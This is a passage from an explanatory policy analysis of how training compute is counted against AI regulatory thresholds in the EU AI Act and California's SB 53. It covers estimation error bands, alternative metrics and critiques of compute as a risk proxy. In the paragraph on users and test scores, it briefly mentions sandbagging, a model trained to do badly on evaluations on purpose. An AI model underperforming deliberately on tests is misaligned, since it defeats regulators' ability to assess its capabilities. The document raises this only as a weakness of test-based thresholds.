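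For the EU threshold, T is 10^25 FLOP, and a model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of it. If the estimate meets the standard, a model reported below this grey band is below the threshold, and one reported above the band is above it. Two providers with identical models could report totals at opposite ends of the band, and only one of them would notify the Commission.

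The margin applies to the estimate and doesn't move the threshold. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith and the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, its estimate is acceptable, but the model is still above the legal threshold. The provider would have to notify the Commission once it learned the true figure. Its own records may already show that the total could be over the threshold, because the guidelines expect providers to document the uncertainty of their estimates, and adding 30% to 9 × 10^24 gives 1.17 × 10^25.

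The guidelines don't cover what a provider in the grey band should do. Notifying as a precaution is burdensome, because a provider that accepts the classification also accepts its duties. An informal conversation with the AI Office would be less burdensome.

Neither SB 53's definitions nor Executive Order 14110 gives any margin around 10^26. If the example developer's figure of 9.9 × 10^25 were accurate only to within 30%, the true total could be anywhere from 6.9 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, and the model would have a nearly even chance of being above the threshold. To be sure of staying under the threshold, the developer would have to keep its estimate to 7.7 × 10^25, which would leave 1.1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a third of what it planned.

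Token logs can reduce the error in the count to well below 30%, but they don't show which tokens the law includes, for example whether it includes the text the model read during its attempts.

### How much a factor of two matters

Heim and Koessler argue that the exact details of the counting method "are not critical" because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of two equals six months of growth, and a 30% overcount equals a little over two months. The EU grey band, from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25, spans about five months of growth.

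This argument works well for frontier models, which are far above the EU threshold. Industry growth doesn't help with a model near a threshold, because that model's own total stays the same. The developer's next model will probably exceed the threshold, but the current one may stay on the market for years without the duties a correct count would have triggered.

Nobody has a reliable count of models near the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues forecast the number above it at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it during 2026, and there were 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't confidently place below it. Those 22 reflect outsiders' uncertainty, and the developers presumably know better.

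As the largest training runs move further above 10^25 FLOP, more of the models near that threshold will come from smaller companies or be the smaller models of large companies.

### Better ways to count operations

**Averaging the two methods.** Erben and colleagues recommend in their annex that regulators take the harmonic mean of the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. For estimates A and B, that is

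2 × A × B / (A + B)

Averaging two estimates stops a developer from choosing the lower one and reduces the effect of an error in either. But the harmonic mean favours the lower number. Estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 have a harmonic mean of 9.9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, while their geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above it. A low estimate that is badly wrong pulls the harmonic mean down even further. If one method gives a model's true total of 2 × 10^25 and the other gives a tenth of that, the harmonic mean is 3.6 × 10^24.

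Averaging the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates works poorly for custom chips. An official can recalculate the architecture-based estimate from parameters and tokens, but the hardware-based one may depend on a peak speed and utilisation that only the developer knows. Averaging the two would make the better-supported figure worse. Averaging also does not help when both estimates leave out the same work.

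**A reference utilisation for each chip.** A regulator could publish a standard utilisation for every accelerator, so that developers would need only their chip-hours and the chip's peak speed to calculate training compute. This would be predictable and easy to check, and it would end the confusion between the different measurements called utilisation.

A standard utilisation figure can be wrong because utilisation depends on the run as much as on the chip. A standard of 40% would put Reflection AI's Beam at 1.0 × 10^25 pre-training operations, about three times the correct figure and just over the EU threshold. A developer that improved its software would get extra operations without reporting them. For a new custom chip, the regulator would also have to base the standard on the developer's own data.

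A high default that developers could replace with measured values would work better. At 60%, the top of the usual range for language models, the example's pre-training alone would come to 9.9 × 10^25, so the developer would have a strong reason to hand over its logs.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute and leaving out fine-tuning and other later work. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that developers would otherwise have to recalculate the total for every fine-tuned version. They also considered the compute used for later work small, at most about 14% of pre-training compute in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Regulators could allow for later improvements by lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten.

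This rule would put the example run at 6.6 × 10^25 and end the disputes over attempts, reward models and synthetic data. But Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, before reinforcement learning took up so much compute, and the rule would conflict with both the AI Act and SB 53.

**Weighting by precision.** Weighting each operation by its bit width, as US export controls do for chips, would remove the choice between peak speeds but reward developers for using short formats. Under a threshold equivalent to 10^25 operations in 16 bits, a developer could do up to 2 × 10^25 operations in FP8 or 4 × 10^25 in FP4, so the most capable models could be ones that stayed below the threshold.

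Erben and colleagues warn that any detailed definition also gives developers an incentive to design training methods that comply technically but evade the purpose of the count. They expect new methods to appear within a year, which is faster than most legislatures can amend a law.

**Moving the threshold.** Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. The grey band would then extend from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26 and include the example run. They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for instance one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. An error in one model's estimate would then change the threshold for every other developer. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total at 5 × 10^26, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25, well below the example run. If Grok 4's true total were 10^27, the threshold would be 10^26, just above the example run. A leading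 company could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

### Measuring something else

Chip-hours are simpler to record than operations, but a threshold in chip-hours would need a different value for each chip. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 3 million chip-hours on Ironwood and 15 million on TPU v5p. The regulator would need each chip's peak speed to set these values, so it would face the same problem with private chips as before.

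Cost is another candidate. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and Heim and Koessler give the same figure, assuming an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. At that price, $7 million buys 3.9 million chip-hours, so the chips would have to average about 72% of their 16-bit peak. At 40%, the run would cost $12.6 million. Converting between cost and operations therefore still depends on utilisation, which is uncertain.

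A cost threshold would also need regular updates, because the same money buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year, or 1.8 times as many after two years. It is unclear whether the cost should include salaries and experiments. A company that makes its own accelerators pays no rental price, and its internal cost may be about half what a customer would pay. Erben and colleagues call a cost threshold feasible but see little advantage in it.

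A test based on a company's revenue doesn't require measuring chips, and large companies already have audited accounts. SB 53's revenue test applies only to companies that the compute threshold already covers. Revenue alone would be a poor replacement for compute because it would cover a large firm's harmless models and miss a start-up that had raised billions and sold little.

Revenue could be more useful for deciding who has to report. If every AI developer above a certain revenue had to file its compute figures, even if they fell below the compute threshold, a company could no longer decide in private that the law didn't apply to it. In California, the example developer would have to show how it calculated its figure of 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

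**Users and test scores.** The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers can count users accurately whatever hardware they use, but only after release. Test scores measure capability more directly, but they depend on how testers phrase the questions, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose (sandbagging).

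Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the total for improvements in training methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with half as many operations, each of its operations counts double. They consider it promising but advise regulators not to use it yet, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure performance. Effective compute would also add uncertainty to a total that is already hard to verify.

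### Compute as a proxy for risk

Some critics object to compute thresholds themselves, however accurately compute is counted. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable. According to Erben and colleagues' summary, she also objects that the US and EU thresholds have no clear scientific basis, that fixed numbers soon become obsolete, and that training compute doesn't reflect the effects of better data and methods.

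Gupta and colleagues make a similar case. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. They also show that image classifiers became more accurate in under a year while the operations they required fell by 42%, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. They want regulators to pay more attention to the data that developers give their models.

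These examples are weaker evidence against the thresholds than they appear. The first compares parameter counts on one narrow task, while the EU threshold applies to general-purpose models. The second must refer to operations per image, since training a modern classifier takes far more than 17.6 billion operations. Both still support the view that a small specialised model can outperform a large general one. A threshold for general-purpose models won't catch a small model that is dangerous in one field. Data would be harder to regulate than compute, because there is no standard way to measure its quality.

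Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, prediction error with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They defend compute only as a first filter, which has to work before training starts. Comparing eleven measures, they rate compute medium for its correlation with risk but high for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and external verification. The rating for external verification is too high for a developer with its own chips.

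Erben and colleagues add that the threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate one that falls below it. This answers Hooker's criticism better in the EU than in California, where SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone.

If the threshold is only a filter, a small counting error does little harm to safety. Models trained with 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP are likely to have similar capabilities, so a regulator loses little by examining one and not the other. The error matters more to the developer, because only the second model is subject to the full set of duties. Under Heim and Koessler's version of the filter, crossing the threshold would lead to notification, testing and a few precautions, and the developer could drop the precautions if the tests found little risk. A developer that counted 20% too high would then pay for an unnecessary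 evaluation, but it would avoid the full duties, which otherwise last as long as the model is on sale.
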